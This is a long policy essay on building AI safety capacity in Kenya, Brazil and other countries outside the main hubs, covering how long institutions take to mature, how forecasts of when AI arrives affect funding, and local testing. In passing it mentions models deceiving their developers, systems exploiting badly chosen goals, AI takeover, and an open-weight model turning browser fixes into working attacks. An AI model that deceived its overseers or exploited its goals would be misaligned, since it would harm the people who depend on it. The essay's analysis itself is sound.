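Canada also built on existing strength. In its first year, the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme awarded $2.4 million to 12 projects (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*). Amii, a partner institute in Alberta, spent the same year assembling a five-person safety team (Amii, 2026). Awarding grants is much faster than finishing the research, so Canada's first year shows how quickly a government can get started.

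China built its counterpart to these institutes from existing bodies. The founding members listed in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* include Tsinghua and Peking universities, state-backed laboratories and government think tanks. But a body that forms quickly may have little influence at home. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that the Chinese government gave its support mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions, and that its immediate priority was economic growth through AI.

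Kenya shows that a country's diplomatic standing in AI safety can far exceed its technical capacity. It joined the international network of AI safety institutes at the network's launch, represented by its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, according to Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. Yet *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) found that no African country had a dedicated safety institute in August 2025, and that only 26.8% of the African states with available measurements showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. Membership in the network required little in any case, since the statement that governments signed in Seoul in 2024 set no specific goals for it, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*.

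Urvashi Aneja, who founded the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, said at an event in February 2026 that many Global South countries were unlikely to have an institute of their own in the near term (Digital Watch, *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*, 2026). She presented a network of independent organisations as a way to fill the gap. Its members can test how AI systems behave in clinics and courts without waiting for a ministry to create an institute, although companies have less reason to give them access to unreleased models.

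### The efforts that stalled

The best-documented efforts are those that survived, so estimates based on how long they took to mature are too optimistic for a new project. Most of the dates also come from the organisations' own funding appeals and announcements, which leave out the bad years.

AI Safety East Africa had a promising first year by most measures. According to Manifund's *AI Safety East Africa (AISEA)*, its volunteers taught 40 learners from six countries in 2025, and 22 finished. Several learners had projects worth continuing, but the group lacked the staff and money to develop them further. Kyalo posted an appeal for $5,000 for the group, which had raised nothing with 29 days left.

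Even AI Safety South Africa's leaders struggled to raise small sums early on. After 18 volunteers had taught a pilot course that 76 people completed, Hyams asked donors for $220 per volunteer in *Paying our teaching assistants for an AISF course* and received nothing. His organisation survived, partly because it already had a small grant from Open Philanthropy. An equally good organisation without that grant might have closed and never appeared in a comparison like this.

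Funding shocks can stop many projects at once. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, AI safety lost a major source of money, and many efforts in low- and middle-income countries slowed or ended. Some organisers could not afford to wait and took other work before grants resumed.

Other groups survive without developing. *AI Safety Hub Free Agency* reports that Japan's AI safety community has never become a continuous hub and that Jakarta's exists only as a WhatsApp group. It calls its plan for new hubs worthwhile even if only half of them last. That figure is a hope, not a measured survival rate, but it illustrates why a funder needs to estimate the chance of failure as well as the time to mature. If half of all new centres fail and the rest take five years to mature, a new centre has a 50% chance of working in year five, even if AI progress stops.

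### What might shorten the wait

AI tools could save the most time in training researchers. A junior researcher in Nairobi with a good coding agent can run experiments that once required an experienced engineer, and can get difficult papers explained at any hour. If such help halved Leong's five years, his first capable researchers would appear midway through year five instead of at the end of year seven, but nobody has yet shown that it does. A junior researcher still has to learn which questions are worth asking, and people usually learn that from someone senior.

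The closest evidence comes from start-ups. Startup Genome reports that companies built around AI reach their first substantial investment about 14 months earlier than other technology companies, and that in Beijing they take seven months on average. The firm suspects that whole clusters will now mature faster too, possibly in five years instead of 20, but admits that it can't prove this. It also sells help with developing clusters, which gives it a reason to tell governments to hurry. Its figures are discouraging for new regions, because the clusters that have sped up tend to be those that already had plenty of capital and talent.

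AI safety has a similar problem. Researchers in Berkeley have the same tools, and some get the newest models first. A regional effort has to catch up with established ones, so tools that help both equally may not close the gap. They help more with work that has no established rival, such as testing a model's safeguards in Hausa. They help least with policy advice, because ministers come to trust an adviser through several years of meetings and sound judgement. AI good enough to remove these obstacles might also replace the local experts, but that affects the capacity's value more than the time needed to build it.

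Remote mentoring already works at some scale. AI Safety Camp, a remote research programme, has run ten times and included people from outside the Bay Area and London. Its organisers say on Manifund that participants have produced new research, found jobs and founded organisations. They don't say how many would have succeeded without the camp. An hour a week with a mentor is also a poor substitute for working beside a colleague.

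A shared office for remote staff can also provide experienced colleagues. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* suggests that a local office could house people who work for organisations elsewhere, including whole teams. The Singapore AI Safety Hub seems to have started this way. At its launch party, its members from FAR.AI, Apart Research and The Future Society gave talks on their work. Newcomers could therefore meet experienced researchers on the first day, without waiting for any to be trained locally.

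Returning emigrants could save more time than any of these. A Kenyan researcher who comes home after five years in London has the experience to supervise others, knows people at the leading organisations, and may understand how Nairobi's ministries work. A centre that hired two such people could skip most of the five to eleven years it would otherwise need to produce its own mentors. There seems to be no published count of how many people have done this in AI safety, and people usually move in the other direction. Even the plan to seed new hubs assumes that organisations in London and San Francisco will sometimes hire away their local leaders.

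Existing universities offer a more dependable start. The University of Cape Town and the Global Centre on AI Governance opened the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security in September 2025 (UCT News, *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*). The hub had academic staff, students and the power to award degrees from the beginning, and British and Canadian public money pays for it. Its plans include an honours course in AI safety (UCT AI Initiative, *About the Hub*). A university is slow to change its courses and priorities, but it is much less likely than a volunteer group to disappear when one organiser leaves.

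### A range for each kind of capacity

The maturation times below are judgements from a few cases, and they apply only to efforts that survive.

| Kind of capacity | With experienced staff or a strong existing institution | Starting with almost nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Training programmes | 6 months to 2 years | 2 to 4 years |
| Policy advice | 1 to 3 years | 3 to 6 years |
| Government evaluation | 1 to 3 years | 3 to 9 years, if the government pays for it |
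| Technical research | 2 to 6 years | 5 to 11 years |

An introductory course can match courses elsewhere almost immediately, because it can use the same materials. A research fellowship takes longer, about three years judging by Cape Town's record, because strong applicants and busy mentors have to believe in it.

The short range for policy advice assumes a founder whom officials already trust. ILINA did not have that trust as an organisation when it started, and after three years it had a published agenda and useful contacts. AI Safety South Africa has brought Thigo into a discussion of safe AI, recorded in Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action*. Neither example shows that a government has changed a decision, so a new group should expect to need at least three years.

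Britain, Singapore and Canada all fit the short range for evaluation. The longer range is for countries without a pool of researchers, which need another two to six years to train some with mentors from elsewhere. Even the longer range assumes that the finance ministry is willing to pay, and an election or a budget crisis could delay the work indefinitely.

The time to mature varies most for technical research, because it depends on where the senior people come from. If a funder starts a policy unit and a technical laboratory in Nairobi at the beginning of 2027, both with inexperienced local teams, the policy unit might be doing good work by some time between 2030 and 2033, while the laboratory would need until some time between 2032 and 2038 if it has to train its own mentors.

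## How to weigh work near the labs now against work that pays off later

If transformative AI arrived in 2036, a policy unit that opened in Nairobi in 2027 and was doing good work by 2031 would have five useful years before then. Extra staff in London could have nine. Counting years like this treats each year's work as equally valuable, but many people in AI safety think leverage is higher on short timelines, meaning that a year's work would change the outcome much more if AI arrived soon. Forethought defines leverage as the expected impact of a strategy if AI arrives at a particular time, leaving aside how likely that time is.

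A grant's expected benefit in a given scenario is the amount it would reduce risk multiplied by the probability of that scenario. Suppose one grant would reduce risk by three units only if AI arrived in 2028, and another of the same size would reduce it by one unit only if AI arrived in 2036. A funder who thought 2036 three times as likely as 2028 would have no reason to prefer either grant.

### How much leverage can change a forecast

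tlevin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, puts rough numbers on the effect. The calculation starts from the dates when people will make the most important decisions about AI, many of which may come after AI reaches any particular level of ability. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, endorsed the shares in the second column below. To adjust them for leverage, tlevin multiplied the first share by three and the last by one third, then rescaled the results to total 100%.

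| Period | Share of decision importance | Multiplier | Share adjusted for leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

An institution ready at the start of 2033 would be in time for 60% of the total before the adjustment and 32% after it. For a training course ready at the start of 2029, the figure falls from 85% to 56%. The adjustment reduces the institution's value by nearly half and the course's by about a third.

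The multipliers are the weakest part of the calculation. They come from answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 survey inside Coefficient Giving, and tlevin admits they may be completely wrong. With multipliers of 1.5 and two-thirds, the institution would still be in time for about half of the total.

### The case for concentrating now

If AI arrives in 2028, nearly all the safety work done by then will have come from people already in the field or about to join it. If it arrives in 2040, governments, universities and thousands of newcomers will have had time to contribute, so each person's share of the work will be smaller. Delaney adds in *What timelines to act on* that most of the world doesn't yet take an imminent leap in AI seriously, so those who do have unusual influence.

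The near future is also easier to plan for. In *AGI Timelines in Governance*, simeon_c (2022) reasoned that if AGI arrived before 2030, one of fewer than 15 organisations in the United States and Britain would most likely build it. Planners who know which companies matter, roughly how their systems work and which politicians oversee them can design research and policy to fit, but anyone planning for 2040 has to guess all three.

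Even short-range predictions can fail. In 2022 simeon_c gave Chinese developers a 35% chance of catching up with Western companies by 2035. By January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek matched one of OpenAI's main advances at much lower cost, *The Game Board has been Flipped* put China only 3 to 12 months behind. A funder who had ruled out work in China because AI would arrive too soon for it to matter would have had to reconsider within three years.

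The argument from access bears most directly on location. Many people in AI safety work at the leading companies or collaborate with them, so those companies are more likely to adopt their ideas. Forethought expects this influence to fade if AI takes longer, because more developers will compete, governments may take control of the projects, and the lead may pass to China. *The Game Board has been Flipped* recommends taking jobs inside the labs. It predicts that companies will use their best models internally for long periods before releasing them, which would leave outside researchers with little to contribute. Even METR, which is already in the Bay Area, was considering offices very near the major labs, according to a planning note from Mox, a San Francisco workspace.

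Delaney also argues that the dates worth planning for depend on how dangerous AI is overall, so two funders with the same timelines can disagree about them. A funder who thinks a catastrophe is fairly unlikely may expect most of the danger to come from AI arriving unusually soon, and so should prepare for that. A funder who thinks a catastrophe is very likely may instead plan for a later arrival, because an early one could be close to hopeless and extra effort might change the outcome only if there is more time.

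After weighing these points against opposing ones, Delaney leans slightly towards the early dates and suggests planning for the date by which one thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. That is about early 2033 on Ord's distribution and about early 2029 on Kokotajlo's from March. An inexperienced policy team in Nairobi that needs three to six years could be ready by early 2033 but not by early 2029.

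### Whether long-term work can wait

The last argument for concentrating near the labs now is that funders can change direction later. If AI hasn't arrived by 2031, they can still open a centre in Nairobi, but it will be too late to do the work that was needed in 2027. Little of the early effort would be wasted, either. Forethought points out that people who prepare for an early arrival form a research community that can later turn to other problems.

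Delaney, who makes this argument, also notes its main exception. Some long-term work, such as building a community, takes years of successive steps that money can't speed up at the end. Leong concluded in 2022 that the last good time to recruit future researchers therefore comes years before the last good time to do research. A funder who discovers in 2035 that São Paulo needs experienced researchers can pay for more students, but those students will still need years to gain experience.

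Waiting has a measurable downside. A laboratory that needs six years to mature and is started at the beginning of 2027 would be ready in early 2033, with about a 70% chance, on Ord's forecast, of being ready before transformative AI arrives. If the funder waits until 2031, that chance drops to about 55%, and even if the laboratory is ready in time, it loses four years of output. In return, the funder gets four years of extra work near the labs and, in the one case in five where transformative AI arrives before 2031, avoids spending money on a laboratory that would have come too late. Someone who believes in roughly a threefold multiplier for early work could reasonably accept that exchange.

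Another difficulty with the reply is that the slowest projects, which most need to start now, are also the most likely to miss the deadline even if they do. Even on Ord's forecast, a regional ecosystem that takes ten years to build has little better than an even chance of being ready in time. The case for starting now is therefore stronger for projects that take around four to seven years, which are too slow to put off but still have a fair chance of finishing in time.

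Field-builders have tried to shorten the path into safety research. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* advises organisers to concentrate on graduate students and skilled researchers who could make a real contribution within two or three years. Younger students take longer. In *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, an organiser estimates that early research experience at the University of Chicago's group saves a student about a year, but that a beginner still needs at least three years to reach a good research organisation. The organiser accepts that this is too slow for the *AI 2027* scenario but defends the approach, arguing that student groups have much more leverage if AI is at least five years away, and admits to some bias on the question.

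### Ord's case for building first

Long before the current forecasts, Ord asked which kinds of effort to prevent human extinction or a similar catastrophe are worth more early and which are worth more late. He discussed this in *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk*, a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project.

Ord's main reason for delay was nearsightedness. People see a distant threat less clearly than a close one, so a researcher who spends a decade on it may work on the wrong risk, or on a part that someone else would have solved anyway. Ord thought direct research done in 2014 could plausibly be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

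Other kinds of work gain from an early start. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, correcting its course sooner prevents more wasted effort. The sooner people are trained or an organisation becomes more efficient, the longer the benefits last. Growth can compound because new recruits bring in others. Ord thought an early hour spent building a movement might well produce a hundred hours of work later. He was less sure about serial depth, the need to finish one stage of research before starting the next. Business examples suggested that this required a head start of only a couple of years.

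He concluded that the field should spend the next decade mostly on growth, self-improvement and finding the right direction, then turn more towards direct research. He relied on surveys in which experts gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040, and the most prominent researchers gave even odds by 2050, so he expected 25 to 35 years before most of the risk arrived. That decade ended in 2024, and his current median of 2038 is only 12 years away. By his reasoning, the field as a whole should by now have moved some way towards direct work.

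Nairobi and São Paulo are at a much earlier stage than the field as a whole. Ord expected growth to be fastest before a movement had reached the people most naturally interested in it, and to level off afterwards. Outside the hubs, many of those people may not have been reached yet. The Cape Town fellowship had more than 1,000 applicants for ten places. But growth that starts late has less time to compound. Ord also warned that expanding too quickly could change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse, and a small new community with one experienced organiser is especially vulnerable to both.

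### Two models with opposite answers

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned some of these considerations into formulas. He compared safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years (*S*) with safety work aimed at AI arriving in 20 to 70 years (*L*).

The value of a little extra work on either problem is the probability of facing that problem, *p*, multiplied by the chance that the extra work solves it. Nobody knew how hard AI safety would be, even to within a factor of ten, so Cotton-Barratt assumed that the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total work. Going from 10 researchers to 20 then helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, and one extra unit of work adds an amount proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is all the work the problem will ever receive before the deadline. He also included a factor *n* for how relevant today's work will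 prove to be, which is Ord's nearsightedness. The first model is:

value of *S* ÷ value of *L* = *p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*) × *n*(*S*)/*n*(*L*) × *r*(*L*)/*r*(*S*)

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated each ratio, and multiplying their medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 ≈ 3.3. They thought early arrival was less than a quarter as likely as late arrival, but by their estimates extra work on the early problem was still about three times as valuable as work on the later one, mainly because they expected the later problem to receive ten times as much work in total.

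The first model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work others do later. In the second model, each problem attracts work at an exponential rate, and a 1% increase in all the work done so far makes every later total 1% larger too. Under logarithmic returns, a 1% increase is worth the same however large the total has become, so the date of the deadline no longer matters. One extra unit is a larger percentage of a small history than of a large one, which leaves only the probabilities and the work already done, *h*:

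value of *S* ÷ value of *L* = *p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*) × *h*(*L*)/*h*(*S*)

The medians now give 0.22 × 3 ≈ 0.66, so work on the later problem is about one and a half times as valuable. The two models give different results because in the first, the many people who will join the field later make today's contribution a smaller part of the whole, whereas in the second, today's contribution brings some of those people in, so its effect grows along with the field.

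Cotton-Barratt deliberately made the two assumptions extreme and expected the truth to lie between them. An engineer in London who tests AI models for dangerous abilities is closer to the first assumption, while a training programme in Delhi is closer to the second if its graduates recruit and teach others. If they take jobs in unrelated fields, the programme has neither advantage.

The estimates also varied enormously, as the full ranges show:

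| Ratio | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work, soon to later | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| Total work, later to soon | 10 | 1.4–30 |
| Past work, later to soon | 3 | 1–10 |

When every ratio is set to its most extreme value, the first model's results range from 0.12 to 153 and the second's from 0.17 to 17. Cotton-Barratt drew only the weak conclusion that the field should put somewhat more into early scenarios, which few people were working on in 2015.

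His figure of 3.3 can't support the case against a centre in Nairobi today, because "soon" in 2015 meant any time before 2035. A centre that opened in 2027 and matured in 2033 would count as preparation for the early scenario. But he called the boundary arbitrary and said others could move it, and moving it to early 2033 gives a rough update. Ord's forecast then gives the early period a 30% chance and the later one 70%, a ratio of 0.43. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which supplied much of AI safety's early money and staff, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At 25%, five more years would roughly triple the total work. If today's work is equally relevant to both periods, the first model gives 0.43 × 3 ≈ 1.3, which favours the early period. If past work also helps both equally, the second model gives 0.43, which favours the later period by more than two to one.

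With Kokotajlo's March figures, the probability ratio is 63% to 37%, or 1.7, and the two models give about 5 and 1.7, so both now favour early scenarios. Under Ord's forecast, then, a funder's choice depends on whether a project makes the field grow, but under Kokotajlo's, even projects that do should aim to pay off before 2033.

### What Forethought adds

Cotton-Barratt models every averted catastrophe as equally valuable, whenever it would have happened. Mia Taylor and William MacAskill dropped this assumption in their January 2026 Forethought note. They argue that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future afterwards is likely to be good, and that this likelihood depends on when AI arrives.

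They imagined AI research becoming fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very likely builds transformative AI, in a world that has barely begun to adapt. By 2035, governments and businesses have had years of practice with AI, though China might be ahead. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, and takeoff is probably slower. For each scenario, Taylor and MacAskill separately estimated the chances of avoiding a seizure of power by a tiny group, avoiding other catastrophes, giving power to people with good enough values, and avoiding later failures of moral reflection or compromise. Multiplying the four chances gave the expected value of a future without an AI takeover, on a scale where 1 is close to the best possible:

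| AI research fully automated by the end of | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Taylor's value for 2035 is 29% higher than for 2027, and MacAskill's is 54% higher. If the two dates were equally likely, someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should therefore plan for 2027 only if they could cut it by at least about 1.3 points there on Taylor's figures, or 1.5 on MacAskill's. This weakens the usual case for short timelines but does not overturn it. If tlevin's threefold multiplier measures only how much risk people can remove, adjusting for these differences in value would reduce it to about two.

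Taylor and MacAskill think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once plausibly clear the threshold, and should focus on scenarios where advanced AI arrives early. They are less convinced that funders clear it, and advise them to plan for dates closer to 2035. In the 2027 scenario, good people would be scarcer than money, and nobody could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in time. A later arrival would give funders time to start organisations and train staff. It might also let them pay for large numbers of human-level AI researchers that people can still control.

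This advice supports the case for a centre in Delhi less than it first appears to. A funder with a million pounds a year, rather than billions, could easily spend it in London. But the shortage of good people affects small funders too. A grant that only moves an experienced researcher from one London organisation to another adds much less to the field than the salary suggests, whereas a training programme might add someone new.

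Planning for 2035 might also mean saving money now. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled a single funder who can save, pay for research, or buy influence over AI development. In most of their scenarios, the funder should spend between 5% and 35% of its capital each year. The field was then spending at most 3%. The top rate applied when safety was hard and the median arrival date was 2030. They found that a funder who expects AI soon should only occasionally save in the hope that it comes late. Their inputs were guesses, and the results are now four years old. The results also concern how fast to spend, so they don't help a funder choose between a centre in São Paulo and an office in Berkeley.

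Forethought reaches a different conclusion about work that aims to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups or protecting public debate. The value of this work depends on civilisation first avoiding an AI takeover. Taylor and MacAskill think civilisation is more likely to avoid one if AI arrives later, so they tentatively suggest planning for dates around 2045. Much of what a Kenyan or Brazilian policy institute would do falls into this category. A funder who cares about fair elections and checks on power in those countries has less reason to give short timelines extra weight than one who cares only about AI takeover.

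China is the only country outside the hubs that the note discusses in any detail. A strong Chinese safety community would take a long time to build, and it would matter more if AI arrived late, when China is more likely to be leading. simeon_c had made a similar case in 2022 and, despite expecting AI fairly soon, wanted funders to hedge by supporting safety work in China, but thought individuals and single organisations were better off choosing one date and planning for it. The argument doesn't apply to Kenya, because nobody expects Kenya to be leading even if AI arrives late.

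Taylor and MacAskill have serious doubts about their numbers. They call several inputs guesses they can't fully explain, and their estimates of the same future differ by a factor of about three to five. Before the exercise, they expected later arrival to lead to better futures. Afterwards, they were very unsure, and thought that a slightly different model, or the same estimates made on another day, could have put 2027 first. They regard the idea that the quality of the future matters to the choice as their main contribution, not the thresholds of 29% and 54%.

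### How far this settles where to work

All of these arguments concern when work pays off, which is only loosely connected to where people do it. Someone in a hub such as Washington might spend two years on a master's degree in public policy, which was not worthwhile in tlevin's example after adjusting for leverage. An adviser already trusted by a ministry in Brasília, outside the hubs, could brief it next month. Short timelines favour the briefing over the degree.

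Short timelines favour the hubs when a project depends on access to the labs. If the best models stay inside a few companies and the critical period is close, a team that needs to study those models should be wherever it can get permission to do so. A researcher who lives across the street from OpenAI may have no more access than one in Cape Town, but companies are more likely to trust people they know, and people get to know one another more easily in the same city.

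Other arguments for the hubs have little to do with timelines. Brookings' *The case for promoting the geographic and social diffusion of AI development* traces the case for industrial clusters back to the economist Alfred Marshall, although it argues that concentrating AI in a few American cities does harm. If researchers do better work when they live near one another, as some critics of new hubs argue, they would do so even if AI were 40 years away. A funder who accepts this should count the benefit once, as a difference in output, and not also as evidence for short timelines.

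Local politics can also matter more than timing. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, argues that middle powers cannot realistically steer frontier AI development in the United States and China, but could do important and neglected work on ensuring that AI is used well at home. If he is right, a Brazilian institute would not gain influence in San Francisco by having ten more years, but its advice on using AI in Brazilian hospitals would still be useful on a three-year timeline.

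Some people even treat short timelines as a reason to move faster outside the hubs. The Centre for Future Generations' *The geopolitics of AGI* considers human-level AI plausible between 2030 and 2040, or earlier, and concludes that European policymakers should take it seriously now. *AI Safety Hub Free Agency* plans to seed new hubs quickly because of short timelines. Both positions also rely on an assumption separate from timelines, that a country will need some expertise of its own when AI arrives.

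A funder can also apply Cotton-Barratt's assumption of logarithmic returns to places. Ten more people on a problem that already has 1,000 increase the total by 1%, while ten more on a problem that has ten double it. The second group would then improve the chance of success on its problem about 70 times as much as the first, so funding it could be worthwhile even if that problem mattered only one-seventieth as much. This exaggerates the advantage, because a team of ten may be too small to achieve anything and the two problems may not be equally hard.

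The advantage also exists only if the problems are different. A Nairobi team that studies how to stop frontier models from deceiving their developers adds to the same body of work as researchers in Berkeley, so it should expect no advantage from its location. If the team helps Kenya decide which foreign AI systems to allow in its hospitals and courts, it may be one of the first groups to do so, and the value of that work depends on how much those decisions will matter once transformative AI exists.

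## How to judge what local capacity is worth after transformative AI arrives

Supporters of safety work outside the hubs often argue that it will matter most after transformative AI arrives. If they are right, a centre in Nairobi could be worth funding even if it matures too late to affect how companies build AI. But a team may have to be ready before arrival even if its most useful work comes afterwards, just as a town needs a fire brigade before it has a fire. A programme that matures late can therefore have a small post-arrival share even when nearly all of its value would have come after arrival.

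If AI takes over from humanity, local safety capacity will be worth nothing afterwards. If governments still govern, local experts could protect their country as powerful AI spreads to it, give its government a real role in international agreements, and make those agreements acceptable to people who had no say in developing AI.

### Deployment: how long a country has to adapt

A dangerous ability usually appears first in a few companies' best models and then spreads. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, explains that the best model costs more to train each year, while the cost of matching any given level of performance falls fast. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a laptop's gaming chip in a couple of years. Governments might monitor the few frontier developers, but they can't contain a given ability, such as helping a novice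 attack a power grid, for long.

Toner's "adaptation buffer" begins when people can clearly foresee what attackers will be able to do and ends when models with that ability are widely available. To prepare for cyberattacks during this period, a government could train critical infrastructure operators, support new defensive tools and plan for recovery. For biological attacks, it could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and improve disease monitoring.

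*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts such measures by when they interrupt a harm. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or more costly, defence stops it from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage if it does succeed. Suppose an attacker uses AI to write convincing emails to hospital staff. The hospital can keep staff contact details private (avoidance), train staff to recognise the emails and restrict access to patient records (defence), and keep back-ups so that doctors can go on treating patients (remedy). A hospital in Nairobi can do all of this without any influence over the company that built the model.

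The buffer for cyberattacks is now a matter of months, judging by open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, matched closed models about four months older on short tasks and almost seven months older on long simulated attacks. Open models from most of 2025 had lagged by 6 to 10 months. Barry later measured a similar lag for GLM-5.3, using different tests, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag in general ability since January 2026 at four months.

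Once a developer has released a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and users can remove the safeguards. Open-weight models are also cheap to use. AISI paid about $85 to run a long simulated attack with one of Anthropic's closed models and estimated the cost at $46 with GLM-5.2.

Attackers can also exploit a second, shorter interval, between the writing of a fix and its delivery to users. A report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page in October 2026 describes how GLM-5.3 turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. Some people called that month's wave of serious vulnerability disclosures "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) cites press reports that emergency cybersecurity teams were under strain. Kenya would struggle to hire such teams from abroad when every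 richer country wanted them too.

Nobody can build a team from nothing inside a buffer of four to seven months, since even an evaluation body with experienced staff needs one to three years to mature. But in six months, an existing five-person unit could read foreign test results and find out which Kenyan hospitals, banks and utilities run the vulnerable software. It could then help those without engineers install fixes, agree with ministries on who may disconnect a compromised network, and rehearse running a hospital without its computers. Most of this depends on telephone numbers, legal powers and working relationships that take longer than six months to acquire.

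Countries outside the hubs may also have to use the buffer without access to the model that started it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws. Most of the named partners were American technology companies and banks. The UK AI Security Institute received access and the EU later received an offer, but most other governments received neither, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). Kenyan defenders who wait for an open-weight equivalent will get it on the same day as attackers. Until then, they depend on published tests and whatever their contacts in London will share.

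But there will be more than one buffer. A unit that is too late for one dangerous ability may be ready for the next, so this kind of work has a fairly high post-arrival share as long as new abilities don't all appear at once.

### A worked case: testing for severe risks in Africa

*Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for local testing. It argues that a system can pass its safety tests in California and still cause a disaster in a country with unreliable electricity and few doctors, because the tests assume conditions that don't hold there.

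Anthropic and OpenAI define catastrophic or severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Ireri and colleagues begin by changing this threshold. They keep the number of deaths but replace the dollar figure with a loss of 5% of a country's GDP, in effect asking for Kenya to get the protection that Britain already has. A $200 billion loss would equal about 6% of Britain's annual output and about 150% of Kenya's. Their threshold would be $180 billion for Britain, close to the companies' own, but $6.5 billion for Kenya.

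A risk must then meet two further conditions. Frontier AI must be essential, meaning the harm would not have reached the threshold without it, and the harm must come suddenly enough to overwhelm a government's normal ability to cope. To find such risks, a team works backwards from past disasters, breaking each down into the hazard (the source of danger), the vulnerability (the weakness that lets it cause harm) and the exposure (where the two meet). The team then asks whether AI could make a similar disaster much worse, and designs a test for that.

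The method could be applied to the $50 million programme that the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced in January 2026 to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. The hazard might be bad advice during an outbreak of a disease that is rare in the training data. Only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. The region also has only about a third of the health workers it needs for universal coverage, so a clinic may have nobody free to catch the mistake. The exposure is large because many clinics would use similar tools. A useful test would give the model local symptoms in the languages nurses use, interrupt the connection, and check whether staff still notice dangerous advice.

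Local teams don't need to do all of this themselves. Ireri and colleagues suggest asking outside AI experts what a model will be able to do, and asking African health officials, biosecurity specialists and conflict analysts what would happen if someone used it there. Kenya already has people who can answer the second question, so a testing unit could start before it had trained many AI researchers.

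The cost is also manageable for a funder with a million pounds a year. Hardware for a mid-sized open model costs about $4,500 to $9,000, and a refurbished cluster for the largest ones costs $40,000 to $300,000 or more. Time is the more serious constraint. Ireri and colleagues warn that researchers may have to collect local data from scratch and could finish after the government has decided to deploy the system. A rougher test with borrowed data might be more useful if it were finished before that decision.

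The proposal is still a framework, and the paper reports no test in which an African team found a severe risk that the developers had missed. Several of its authors also work for organisations that would benefit from funding for such tests. But they openly say they see no distinctively African way for a model to become misaligned, because a system that learns to exploit a badly chosen goal will do so in Lagos as readily as in London. African conditions might reveal the failure sooner, which is a reason to run tests in Nairobi but not to move alignment theory there.

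Their definition also leaves out slow harms, which may be among the most important for poorer countries. Leicht worries that AI could take work and income from people in middle powers and send the revenue to American companies. The US government could tax those companies and redistribute the money, but a Brazilian government might have little to tax. A testing unit that looked only for sudden disasters would miss this, so Brazil would also need economists and tax officials who understood AI.

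### Governance: bargaining power before and after arrival

An international agreement on AI needs governments that can negotiate and enforce it. To limit the largest training runs, for example, officials would have to agree on the limit, inspect data centres and punish operators who exceeded it. Operators could easily exceed the limit in a country that had data centres but no competent inspectors.

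Kenya already belongs to a network of AI safety institutes that Chatham House wants governments to strengthen so that it can handle international crises. The argument rests partly on the cyberattacks of 2017, when a malicious program disrupted hospitals across England and infected more than 200,000 computer systems worldwide before a researcher found a way to stop it. In such a crisis, governments need reliable technical advice and private lines of communication with one another and with companies. Crises often give governments the political support to create new institutions afterwards, but they have to handle the first one with the people they already have.

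Bargaining power may disappear even faster than the chance to prepare. An essay in Forethought's newsletter describes a scenario in which American companies develop superintelligence and the United States comes to produce perhaps 99% of the world's output. It suggests a two-stage plan for democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan and South Korea.

In the first stage, they keep as much economic and military strength as possible, mainly by securing access to the best models. They could host American data centres in return for guaranteed access, invest in AI companies, or support American foreign policy. They would also need a credible alternative, which in practice means a willingness to deal with China. Later they might demand the ability to shut down American data centres if the United States broke its promises. In the second stage, they press for any superintelligence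 to refuse to help one country crush the others.

The second stage becomes less likely to work with every year of delay, because the United States needs its allies less as it pulls ahead. Even if Brazil had an excellent negotiating team ready two years after transformative AI arrived, the country might no longer have much to offer. The essay therefore advises governments to start pressing now, for example by asking what rules govern the models that the US government uses. It acknowledges that the second stage may be impossible, because the United States would have to permanently give up its power to retrain or replace the system, and outsiders would have to verify that it had done so.

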